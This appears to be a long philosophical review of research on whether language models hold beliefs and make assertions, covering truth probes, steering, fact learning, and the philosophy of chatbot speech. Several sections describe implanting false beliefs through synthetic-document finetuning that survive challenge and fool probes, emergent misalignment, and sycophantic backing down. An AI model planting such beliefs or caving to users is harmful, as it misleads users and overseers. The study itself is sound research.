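When λ is 0, this direction is the best probe. As λ grows, it approaches the plain difference between the averages. A harder push disrupts the model more, so the comparison used pushes that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

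Pushing along the best probe's direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as pushing along the difference between the averages. In all three models, the best direction for steering differed from the best one for probing, both for truthfulness and for sentiment, the other concept tested this way. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The gap in steering effect was less stable. Removing an instruction from Gemma's prompts made the probe's direction steer better than the difference between the averages, though a direction in between did better still.

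A weak effect from pushing a model along a probe's direction is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use information about truth. Finding another direction with a strong effect doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects, either. Pushing along the difference between the averages made the true answer roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as likely relative to the strongest false one, which may not be enough to change the model's answer. Some of that effect could come from style, since the push may favour caution if the true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be more cautious than the false ones.

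Ying and colleagues found much smaller effects when they steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which doesn't help with factual questions. The directions that helped worked mainly by making wrong answers less likely, and mostly on questions where the model already favoured the right answer.

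Truth directions thus meet the use criterion only weakly. None of these steering experiments tested whether changing the marker for one claim changes a decision, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's record-player example. Marks and Tegmark altered what they took to be the marker for a statement and asked the model whether that same statement was true. Choosing a true answer is a natural use of a belief, but people also use beliefs to draw conclusions and decide what to do.

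### Confidence is easier to move

There is stronger evidence that models use a related state, their confidence in their own answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first required models to answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and measured their confidence from the probabilities they assigned to the options. They then repeated the questions and allowed the models to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its earlier confidence was about 77%, and this confidence predicted whether it declined far better than the difficulty of the question did.

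To test whether confidence caused the choice to answer or decline, the team steered Gemma 3 27B along the difference between its average activations on 25 questions it was confident about and 25 it was less confident about. It had answered all 50 correctly. Without steering, Gemma declined to answer 28.2% of 500 other questions. It declined 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Between those two extremes, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

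This change in behaviour is far larger than any produced with a truth direction in the experiments above, but the way the team chose the 50 questions makes it harder to interpret. They ranked questions by how much more probability Gemma gave its best answer than it gave the option to decline. The resulting direction may therefore include a tendency to decline, and pushing the model along that tendency would change how often it declined, whether or not it used confidence to decide.

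Kumaran and colleagues calculate that about two-thirds of the effect came from a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift also includes the probability of declining. A direction built from the first round, when declining wasn't an option, would be a cleaner test. Even that direction would measure confidence rather than truth. Gemma's activations just before it answered only weakly predicted whether it would be right (AUROC 0.59).

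This kind of steering seems to work mainly where the model's answers already vary. Sadeghi and Becker pushed their three models towards "unknown" on questions about little-known facts. Among questions the models had got wrong, the share they declined to answer rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where their answers varied across repeated attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where they consistently repeated the same error. The push rarely produced a correct answer, even when the model had given one in another attempt.

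### Three directions in one small model

Poulis, Ying, and Sadeghi and Becker all worked with Llama 3.1 8B, so their results together come closest to testing one model on all four criteria. The model does well on accuracy for simple facts and handles negation in its later layers. Its truth directions carry over to some new tasks but not to harder ones, and steering along them has modest effects. But each team tested a different direction. Poulis and colleagues made most of their comparisons between tasks at layer 25, while the steering experiments used layers 14 and 15 and directions built from other data.

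So no single direction in this model may pass every test. Researchers could check by reversing a direction that handles negation and new topics for a particular claim, then seeing whether the model's later conclusions and decisions change to match. They could do the same with larger open models, where most of the evidence so far is about reading the model's representation of truth rather than changing it. Outsiders can't run these tests on closed models such as GPT-4o, because the tests require access to the activations. No one has publicly tested whether a truth direction meets the four criteria in the chatbots most people use.

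## How does training give a model its beliefs?

A probe can find information about truth in a finished network, but it can't show how it got there. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the simple sum that Schneider discusses. Schneider quotes the team's leader, Joshua Batson of Anthropic, on how the model's structures formed: "That's a profound question that we don't address at all in this work." The labels "belief" and "conceptual" for these structures are Schneider's, as are the quotation marks around them. Anthropic's post introducing the study, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), explains that models develop their own strategies during training.

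Other researchers invent facts, control how often and in what words those facts appear in a model's training data, and then test what the model has learned.

### The life of Anya Briar Forger

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and trained small networks from scratch on six-sentence biographies of them. Because the people were invented, the networks could not have learned about them anywhere else. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Allen-Zhu and Li then taught the networks to answer questions about half of the people and tested the networks on the other half.

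When each person had only one biography, the network learned to recite the biographies, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about people in the test half. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because they always came straight after the name. Using a larger network and showing it each biography 1,350 times didn't solve the problem.

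Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies, each with different wording and a different sentence order. It was 41% with five wordings in the same sentence order, and about 70% with one wording in five different sentence orders.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li fed biographies to the trained networks and used probes to try to read each fact from the activations at different points in the text. In the network that had seen one biography per person, a probe placed right after Anya's name identified her employer with about 2% accuracy, close to guessing. Accuracy stayed there until the word just before "Meta Platforms", where it jumped to almost 100%. The network had learned something like "a person born on October 2, 1996, who studied communications at MIT, works for Meta". A question that mentions only Anya doesn't supply those clues. When the training biographies gave their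 sentences in varying orders, her name was the only clue that always came before her employer, and the probe could read all six facts almost perfectly right after her name.

A dispositionalist would say that the first network was disposed to complete one passage correctly, which is far from believing that Anya works for Meta. The second network comes much closer to believing it, although both networks had read about the same job.

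The network doesn't necessarily need five biographies of Anya to answer questions about her. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave varied biographies to only some of the people, whom they call celebrities, the network also got better at answering questions about everyone else. It seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies to tie facts to names. When questions and answers about half the people were mixed into the training text from the start, the network answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even with one biography per person.

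### How often a fact must appear

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to follow the learning as it happened. They compared each network's error with that of an ideal guesser who knows how common each answer is but nothing about any particular person. For birthplaces, the guesser's average error is

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of people born in city c. With 200 equally common cities, H is ln 200, or about 5.3. A network with a lower error must know something about individuals. The team tested each person with sentence patterns that hadn't appeared in that person's training biographies, so a network couldn't succeed by reciting.

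The networks quickly learned which answers were common and reached the guesser's level. Their error then stayed there for a long time before falling again as they learned who was born where. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. If each training step covers B biographies and there are N people, each person has appeared about

t × B / N

times after t steps. When N doubles, the plateau lasts about twice as long, so it ends after roughly the same number of appearances per person. One explanation is that a network has to meet the same person several times before it can detect that the details belong to that person and aren't random.

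During the plateau, the network also develops the attention patterns it needs to get from a name to a fact. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new network the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. Making some people appear more often than others in the training data also shortened the plateau, but the network then took longer to learn about the rarest people. The network learned most when it trained on a small group first and on everyone later.

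How many mentions a model needs to learn a fact depends on the model's size, how varied the wording is and what the model has already learned, so these experiments don't give a number that would be enough for every fact in every model.

### From "A is B" to "B is A"

A model that has read thirty differently worded sentences saying that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* may do no better than guessing when a user asks who directed it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Reversal Curse* by training GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. When the training sentences and the question both started with the name, the model gave the right description 50% of the time. When the training sentences started with the name but the question started with the description, it never gave the right name, and it gave that name no higher probability than a random name from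 the training set. For facts it had learned with the description first, accuracy was 96.7% when the question also started with the description and 0.1% when it started with the name.

The team also found 1,573 pairs of real celebrities and parents for which GPT-4 could name the parent when given the celebrity. When given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of these facts appeared in GPT-4's training text.

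One possible explanation is that training on "Daphne Barrington directed" makes the film's title more likely after her name but doesn't make her name more likely after the title. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model that stores its associations in a table of weights. Training on names followed by descriptions fills in the weights from names to descriptions but leaves the weights from descriptions to names at zero. Given a description, the model then scores the right name no higher than any wrong one, as Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-3.

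Models can easily say who directed the film if the sentence about Daphne Barrington is in the context window, so their failure isn't caused by an inability to reason about reversal. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that networks in a controlled experiment understood inverse relations, and that training them on facts in both orders almost closed the gap. But Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that even trillions of words don't solve the problem, because most facts are rare. They trained models on text backwards as well as forwards, keeping names intact, which helped considerably.

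Newer models still have the problem when they are trained in the standard way. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B had near-zero accuracy on facts tested in the reverse direction, although its training text showed many other facts in both directions. Reverse accuracy on invented celebrities rose to 45% when the researchers sometimes hid the name during training and made the model fill it in. It fell back to zero when they never hid the name.

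Coda-Forno and colleagues then applied a simple probe to the improved model's activations, and it couldn't distinguish a fact and its reversal from two unrelated facts. If the model had learned a single fact that it could use in both directions, its activations for the two versions should have been related in some special way. The model therefore seems to have stored two separate entries, though the probe might have missed a more complicated link between them. A representationalist who expects one internal state behind both answers would have to say that the model has two beliefs where a person would have one.

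### Facts that models store but can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded at either of two tasks, one of which was to supply the fact when given the passage that led up to it. They counted it as recalled only if the model also answered four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which was stricter for recall than for storage. The facts also came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training.

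The pattern still fits the experiments with invented people. Leading models had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones but were much worse at recalling the rare ones, often by more than 25 percentage points. They also did worse on reversed questions, except when the questions were multiple choice. The options in a multiple-choice question include the missing name, so the model may be able to start from each name and check what it has learned about that person. People can also recognise a name they can't recall, and we don't conclude that they never had the belief. When the models could reason before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

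### What post-training changes

Some post-training gives a model better access to what it has already learned, so that it gets better at expressing or using a belief it may already have had. Allen-Zhu and Li taught their networks to answer questions about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. The networks could answer questions about Anya, who was in the test half, only if pretraining had linked her job to her name. Calderon and colleagues likewise expect post-training to help with facts that models have stored but can't recall.

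Post-training can also change what the network has stored, sometimes by accident. When Zucchet and colleagues trained an already trained network on biographies of new people, it lost much of what it had stored about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies limited the lasting damage but didn't prevent the initial forgetting. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the team thinks the new facts overwrote old ones in the parts of the network that store them.

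Training on human ratings is harder to classify, because when a model learns to agree with users, it is often unclear whether its beliefs have changed. Researchers have a better chance of finding out when they choose which belief to train into the model and can compare the model before and after training.

### Making a model believe that cakes bake at 450°F

Synthetic document finetuning trains a finished model on thousands of invented texts that present a claim as true. One such claim in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the standard temperature is 350°F. The researchers first write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background and likely consequences. A language model then proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and specific ideas for each type. It writes,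 criticises and revises the documents.

The team trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The training worked like pretraining, except that every invented document began with a special tag that the model didn't have to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, usually one per copy of the model, and compared the results with those of two other methods. One put the most convincing prompt they could find in the context window. The other, AlphaEdit, alters the weights responsible for particular associations.

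A model that believes the false claim about cakes should apply it even when a request doesn't mention it. The team therefore asked for computer code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, and similar things. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. The documents and the prompts both usually produced answers that fitted the false claim, even on tasks several steps removed from it, but AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so.

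These tests resemble Herrmann and Levinstein's record-player example more closely than the steering experiments do, because they check whether a changed belief leads to different decisions. But the training altered the network in many ways at once, so the tests can't show that a truth direction was responsible.

The researchers then told the models that their training had included something false and instructed them to answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The models often gave up beliefs that came from a prompt but kept most of those that came from documents, and some defended them with details from the invented world. Longer reasoning made little difference in another model, Qwen3 32B, which sometimes considered 350°F but still chose 450°F.

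A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tried to combine the two approaches by training models on documents paired with lists of facts in the prompt. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but they gave way under repeated challenge more than beliefs from documents did.

Slocum and colleagues first used ordinary truth probes to compare the implanted claims with real knowledge. Except for the most obvious falsehoods, the probes usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But the probes gave the same result for claims supplied in a prompt, and the models often abandoned those claims when challenged. So a probe classifying a claim as true doesn't show that the model's belief in it is stable.

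The team's stricter test looked for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 claims they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 claims and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each claim. Plausibility strongly affected how well a false claim did in all these tests.

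| Kind of false claim | Example | Result of document training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia dropped its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually survived challenge; the strict probe caught none of five |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually survived challenge; the strict probe missed three of five |
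| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually survived challenge, but the strict probe generally caught it |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under challenge, and the strict probe generally caught it |

The results for recent events are less impressive than they look, because many of these claims were already plausible to the model before it was trained on the documents. Claims about earlier events and technical errors were less plausible to it at the start, so the documents had to change its beliefs more. After training on the false law of gravity, the model used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

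When the strict probe flags a claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it either. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference. The probe also relied partly on a feature associated with hypotheticals, so the model may have treated some claims more like suppositions than facts.

### Four worlds from the same tasks

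Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used this method to implant a general view of the people who use chatbots. They started with 1,625 realistic situations, such as a researcher using a chatbot to review the literature on a topic. They then had a model write four versions of each document, each set in a different world. In the first world, people mostly use chatbots to help others, and in the second, to exploit others. In the third, they mostly pursue legitimate goals of their own, and in the fourth, they mostly just want to get the task done. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3 32B on the 12,358 documents from each world.

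Kumar and colleagues checked which world each copy accepted by using a truth probe trained on the original model with statements about cities and translations. In each copy, the probe gave higher scores to claims from the world that copy was trained on than to claims from the other three. The pattern held when the researchers negated the claims. This is good evidence that the training changed more than the models' answers, but it doesn't completely rule out that the probe was responding to how familiar the claims had become.

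The copies also behaved differently. The one trained on the exploitative world saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. In a trust game, it could send up to $10 to another player, who received triple what it sent and could return some of it. It sent 8 cents on average to a person with a record of returning little, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record would decide how much came back.

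The models' predictions didn't always explain their choices. After a chatbot user had been generous in ten exchanges, the copies from the helpful and exploitative worlds both predicted they would get about $15 back if they sent everything. Yet the copy from the helpful world sent about $8.60, and the other sent $3.70. An interpretationist could say they had the same belief about the money but different desires, or that the stated prediction didn't reveal what the second copy really expected.

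Beliefs changed even when documents about the exploitative world made up only 1% of the training text. The descriptions of the four worlds conflict on why most people use chatbots, so they can't all be right, but the same procedure led each copy of the model to believe the description it was trained on.

### Is frequency evidence?

If a model believes something because certain words often appeared together in its training text, that belief can still rest on evidence, since how often people write something can be evidence that it is true. People write that Paris is in France much more often than they write that it is in Peru, because it is in France. Someone who had never seen a map could reasonably learn the fact from what they wrote.

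How much the repetition is worth depends on whether the writers are independent. Suppose there are two equally likely answers and each writer is right 80% of the time. One report makes its answer four times as likely as the other. Three independent reports that agree make it

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

times as likely, or about 98% certain. If two of the writers simply copied the third, their agreement adds nothing, and the answer is still only 80% certain. Next-token prediction has no built-in way to tell these cases apart. The 40,000 documents about cakes all come from one description, so together they are worth no more than that description.

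Factors other than frequency also affect what a model believes. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured claims from sources that looked trustworthy. They also found that training on similar numbers of documents works much better for a plausible claim than for an absurd one. A model may weigh a new claim against what it already believes, or the old text may outnumber the new, since the model was trained on far more physics that fits the true law of gravity than a false one.

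A reliabilist would judge the belief by how often this kind of learning leads to truth. Learning from text people wrote because they knew the facts may be reliable, but learning from documents somebody invented to mislead is not. The model's belief about Paris could therefore be justified and its belief about cakes unjustified, even though the same kind of training produced both.

An access internalist would ask what reasons the model is aware of. The model can't look back at its training documents, but most people can't remember where they learned that Paris is in France either. A model trained on the cake documents can defend 450°F with details it has learned, like a person who grew up with a forged encyclopedia. If a model can be aware of reasons at all, an internalist might consider its belief justified even though it is false and the process that produced it was unreliable.

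## Does a chatbot say what it believes?

The copy of Llama trained on the invented cake documents wrote what that training seemed to have made it believe. In other cases, a chatbot's words may not match its beliefs, such as when it writes as Charles Darwin, agrees with a user who is wrong, or describes a method it never used. Before calling any of this lying or pretending, we need to know whether a chatbot asserts anything.

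### The case for chatbot assertion

To assert something is to vouch for its truth, not just to produce the right words. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that someone can say "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone, without asserting it. Ants that happened to trace the same words in the sand wouldn't be asserting anything either.

A chatbot's answer to a geography question looks much more like an assertion. It serves to inform, and people keep using chatbots partly because such answers are right often enough. Chatbots also seem to switch between kinds of speech, such as asking questions, giving warnings and making up stories. People complain of hallucination when an answer is false but not when a bedtime story contains a dragon, which makes sense only if the chatbot presents the answer, unlike the story, as fact. After answering, a chatbot also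 often gives reasons, responds to objections and backs down when shown to be wrong, as we expect of someone who has made a claim.

The main reason for doubt is that assertion seems to require a mind of a certain kind. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that asserting something involves deciding whether to say what you believe, though a liar can assert something without believing it. On this view, a system that couldn't have beliefs couldn't assert anything, or lie. On Paul Grice's stricter account, the speaker must intend the hearer to believe something, to recognise that intention, and to hold the belief partly because of that recognition. Williams and Bayne cite studies that found language models still reason unreliably about other people's minds, but they also note that Grice's conditions may be too demanding for ordinary conversation between adults.

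### Having something to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) draw on the social rules of assertion to set two requirements for a system to count as asserting something. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it, as we do when we stop trusting someone who has misled us. A base model fails the first requirement because its training rewards only prediction. A model fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but they argue that it still fails the second.

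In Williams and Bayne's account of the argument, a speaker is open to sanction if hearers keep track of its credibility, if it is sensitive to their doing so, and if losing credibility is bad for it. Users do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and post-training with human ratings makes a model sensitive to people's judgements. But a thermometer could also meet the first two conditions if it had a button for people to press when a reading was wrong, and cleaned and recalibrated itself after enough presses. It would still be odd to say that people were punishing the thermometer, or that it asserted the temperature. The thermometer has nothing at stake, and current chatbots seem to have nothing at stake either. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, before a loss of credibility could be bad for it.

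Under this requirement, whether a chatbot can assert anything depends on whether it has interests, which may be even harder to establish than whether it has beliefs. The requirement may also wrongly exclude small children. Williams and Bayne observe that losing credibility isn't clearly bad for a toddler, but a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day seems to be telling us something. Defenders of the requirement could reply that a toddler at least has interests, and will soon learn that being believed serves those interests.

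Even if the chatbot has nothing to lose, the company behind it might. On the proxy view, a chatbot speaks for someone else, like a girl who asks a shopkeeper for flour on her father's behalf. This view works for a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for every one. It works less well for a general chatbot. When ChatGPT dated the Mona Lisa to 1802, nobody at OpenAI had decided to tell anyone that. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also rejects the proxy view and argues that responsibility for the words seems to belong to the chatbot itself. So either chatbots don't really speak, or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility to include them.

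### Make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) accepts that chatbots don't really speak. According to the standard theories, words have meaning because speakers intend to communicate something, because they follow conventions they could have broken, or because the right kind of causal history connects their words to things. Chatbots seem to meet none of these conditions, so their output is literally meaningless. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou" has learned something.

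Mallory's explanation is that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who talks. Such games can teach us about the real world. If you tell a friend that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, she imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Users needn't be confused about what the chatbot is. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but she still asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion, but Mallory thinks it makes more sense to say that she imagined a listener while knowing it was a program.

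The account has become harder to defend since 2023. Mandelkern and Linzen reply directly to one of the three tests, arguing that a model's words can inherit their reference from the people who wrote the training text. Williams and Bayne also object that, for Mallory, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop. If a model's activations track whether a statement is true, and this affects its answers even slightly, then a chatbot differs from a calculator in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. Mallory applied the theory only to the chatbots of the time and allowed that later systems might have intentions of their own.

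### Indifference to truth

Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. A liar, by contrast, pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Hicks and colleagues (2024) argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which is not. A system with no attitudes has no concern for the truth, so on their view it produces at least the soft kind.

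Fisher replies that this argument would also apply to wind that makes a "shhh" sound in the trees. The wind has no concern for the truth, but it isn't bullshitting, because it isn't saying anything. If chatbots are equally mindless, they aren't saying anything either, so they can't be indifferent to whether what they say is true. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't mention attitudes. A model bullshits when it answers a request for facts with a claim without first assessing whether the claim is true.

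This turns an argument about minds into a question about how a model produces its output, and the answer can vary between systems and even between versions of one system. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave Fisher a cheerful account of how former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond in front of photographers. When the same prompt was entered a month later, the reply was that there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers, but developers could instead have trained it to reply cautiously to questions like this without any checking.

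Better evidence comes from Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, in which GPT-4o tended to decline questions when its earlier confidence was low. A model that does this takes some account of whether its answer is likely to be right. Confidence isn't the same as checking the truth. Still, by Fisher's definition, the charge of bullshit seems too broad for chatbots in general, though it may be fair for a particular answer.

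### Something like a toddler

Williams and Bayne think that each side is partly right, and propose calling chatbots "proto-asserters". A child who takes a few wobbly steps is neither a walker nor a non-walker. Similarly, a toddler who says "zoo!" may only half understand her words and have little idea of what her listener knows. Chatbots also have some of the abilities that assertion requires, but in a different mix. For instance, they follow the norms of defending and withdrawing claims better than any toddler. Still, Williams and Bayne suspect that toddlers are closer to full assertion overall.

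Green and Michel, who wrote about the police department, argue that assertion doesn't come in degrees. It is hard to see what half a bet or half a promise would be. The comparison with toddlers is a good answer, since children do somehow get from babbling to asserting. But I can hold an adult to what she asserts, and I mostly can't do that with a toddler, so the label "proto-asserter" leaves open how far I can hold a chatbot to its words.

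### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

Researchers can test whether chatbots understand what assertion requires of other speakers, whether or not chatbots meet that requirement themselves. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could easily be true. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it, and then denies believing it in the second. If she is only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, she isn't asserting it, so the two halves don't conflict.

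Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and K2-Horizon families. They wrote 200 sentences such as "The side gate is closed" and gave each three endings: "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence), "but that's okay" (an ordinary sentence) and "but it isn't" (a contradiction). They told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted ordinary sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and contradictions least often, the same order as people. Rewording Moore's sentences rarely made the models more willing to accept them, so the models probably hadn't just memorised that a particular wording was wrong.

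In another condition, a teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin, whose worksheet says "The side gate is closed", says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 points when they didn't. The classroom setting might have made the models more lenient about everything, so the team also tried a sentence that wasn't on the worksheet, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that." Its acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most of the models were therefore responding to the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it out.

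The next question was how they did it. In a standard theory of communication, a listener works out a speaker's situation by asking when she would say what she said:

Pr(situation | sentence) ∝ Pr(situation) × Pr(she says the sentence | situation)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If the last term is zero, the whole product is zero, however common the situation is. So if a model gives zero probability to Robin saying a sentence in some situation, it should rule out that situation when she says it.

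Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations involving a character named Robin, which differed in the facts, her evidence, what she believed and whether she was asserting anything. They asked each model how likely she was to say various sentences in each situation. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and asked how likely each situation was. One situation is like having good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still feeling that it isn't. Most of the models rated Robin likely to follow her belief and say that the walkway isn't safe, and many ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is." But when given that sentence, several of the same models rated this situation as fairly likely.

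Such mismatches were common. After saying that Robin would never use Moore's sentence in a given situation, models still treated that situation as a possible explanation for her using it 2% to 34% of the time, depending on the model family. When the models reasoned first, the range rose to between 27% and 58%.

The team also analysed 1,741 of the models' written reasoning traces. When the sentence came without context, the models rejected it in 70% of the traces by citing a rule, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. In none of them did a model reason from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Claude Haiku 5.5 cited the rule in every trace about the walkway case and treated it as decisive in about half of them, although the context gave Robin a good reason to say the sentence. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned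 the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

The traces are weaker evidence for this than the mismatches because, as the team acknowledges, a trace may not describe the computation that produced the verdict. The team also compared the models with an ideal listener rather than with people, who may be inconsistent in the same tasks. Finally, every question was about Robin, and a model that reasons badly about Robin might still keep its own statements in line with its beliefs, just as a person can speak honestly without being able to explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence. To find out whether a model does this, researchers have to compare what it writes with another measure of what it believes.

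### Playing Darwin

Role-play is the clearest case in which a chatbot could say things it doesn't believe. Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five types of person from past eras. For each character, they wrote false statements the character would have believed, such as that light waves travel through a substance called the luminiferous aether, and other false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

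They then used a truth probe and two tests of behaviour. They scaled the probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. In one behavioural test, they wrote a false claim into the model's reply, as if the character had just made it, and responded, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim.

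A prompt alone made the model give the character's name, birthplace and occupation every time, but it changed the probe's readings very little. Further training on 300 answers in character didn't change them much either. The researchers compared this with a deeper kind of character training, in which the model learned from a written description of the character's outlook and from descriptions of itself in the character's voice. They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, here bad medical advice, leads it to express harmful views on many other subjects.

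| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in probe score towards "true" | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers different falsehoods from the others, so it isn't strictly comparable. The shift of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. Comparing the first two rows is more informative. After the lighter training, the model gave up most of the character's false beliefs at the first challenge, but it stood by 65% of the true statements that the character would also have accepted. It often withdrew a claim while still talking like the character, so it hadn't simply dropped the role.

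The probe and the challenge also agreed on individual claims, though only loosely. The model defended about 7% of the claims with fairly low probe scores and 27% of those with fairly high ones. This makes it less likely that either measure is just noise, but how plausible a claim sounds could still explain both its probe score and whether the model defends it.

These results support the idea that, in ordinary role-play, an instance can keep its own view of the facts while it writes a character who disagrees. Asking for Darwin mostly doesn't change what the model takes to be true. With deeper training, the role and the belief start to become harder to separate. The model trained this way also denied modern facts about 37 percentage points more often than the original did. Developers use extensive post-training to create the helpful assistant that most people talk to, so the assistant's statements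 may be closer to the model's beliefs than Darwin's are, but Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test the assistant in this way.

### Giving way to the user

The same experiment shows how easily models give up true claims. The challenge "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" contains no argument and names no expert. But when challenged this way after the lighter training, Llama failed to stand by about a third of the true statements it had supposedly just made. The version with emergent misalignment failed to stand by about two-thirds of ordinary truths.

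A model that backs down may have changed its mind, may never have had a settled view, or may be saying what the user wants to hear, which is called sycophancy. In an Anthropic experiment on sycophancy, models praised arguments more warmly after the user said they liked them. But a model told that experts disagree could have a good reason to change its mind, since real expert disagreement would be a reason to doubt most claims. Ying and colleagues' truth probes didn't resolve which explanation is right.

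A chatbot's behaviour later in the conversation could help show what it believes. Suppose the user who got a chatbot to agree that Sydney is Australia's capital then asks it to plan a visit to the national parliament. If it books a hotel in Canberra, its agreement probably didn't reflect its belief. If it books one in Sydney, it may have changed its mind, or it may still be going along with the user. One test isn't enough, as the results for the lightly trained characters show. The model reasoned from the false claims more than twice as often as it defended them, so either it gave up some claims it would still use, or it used some claims only because they were already in the conversation.

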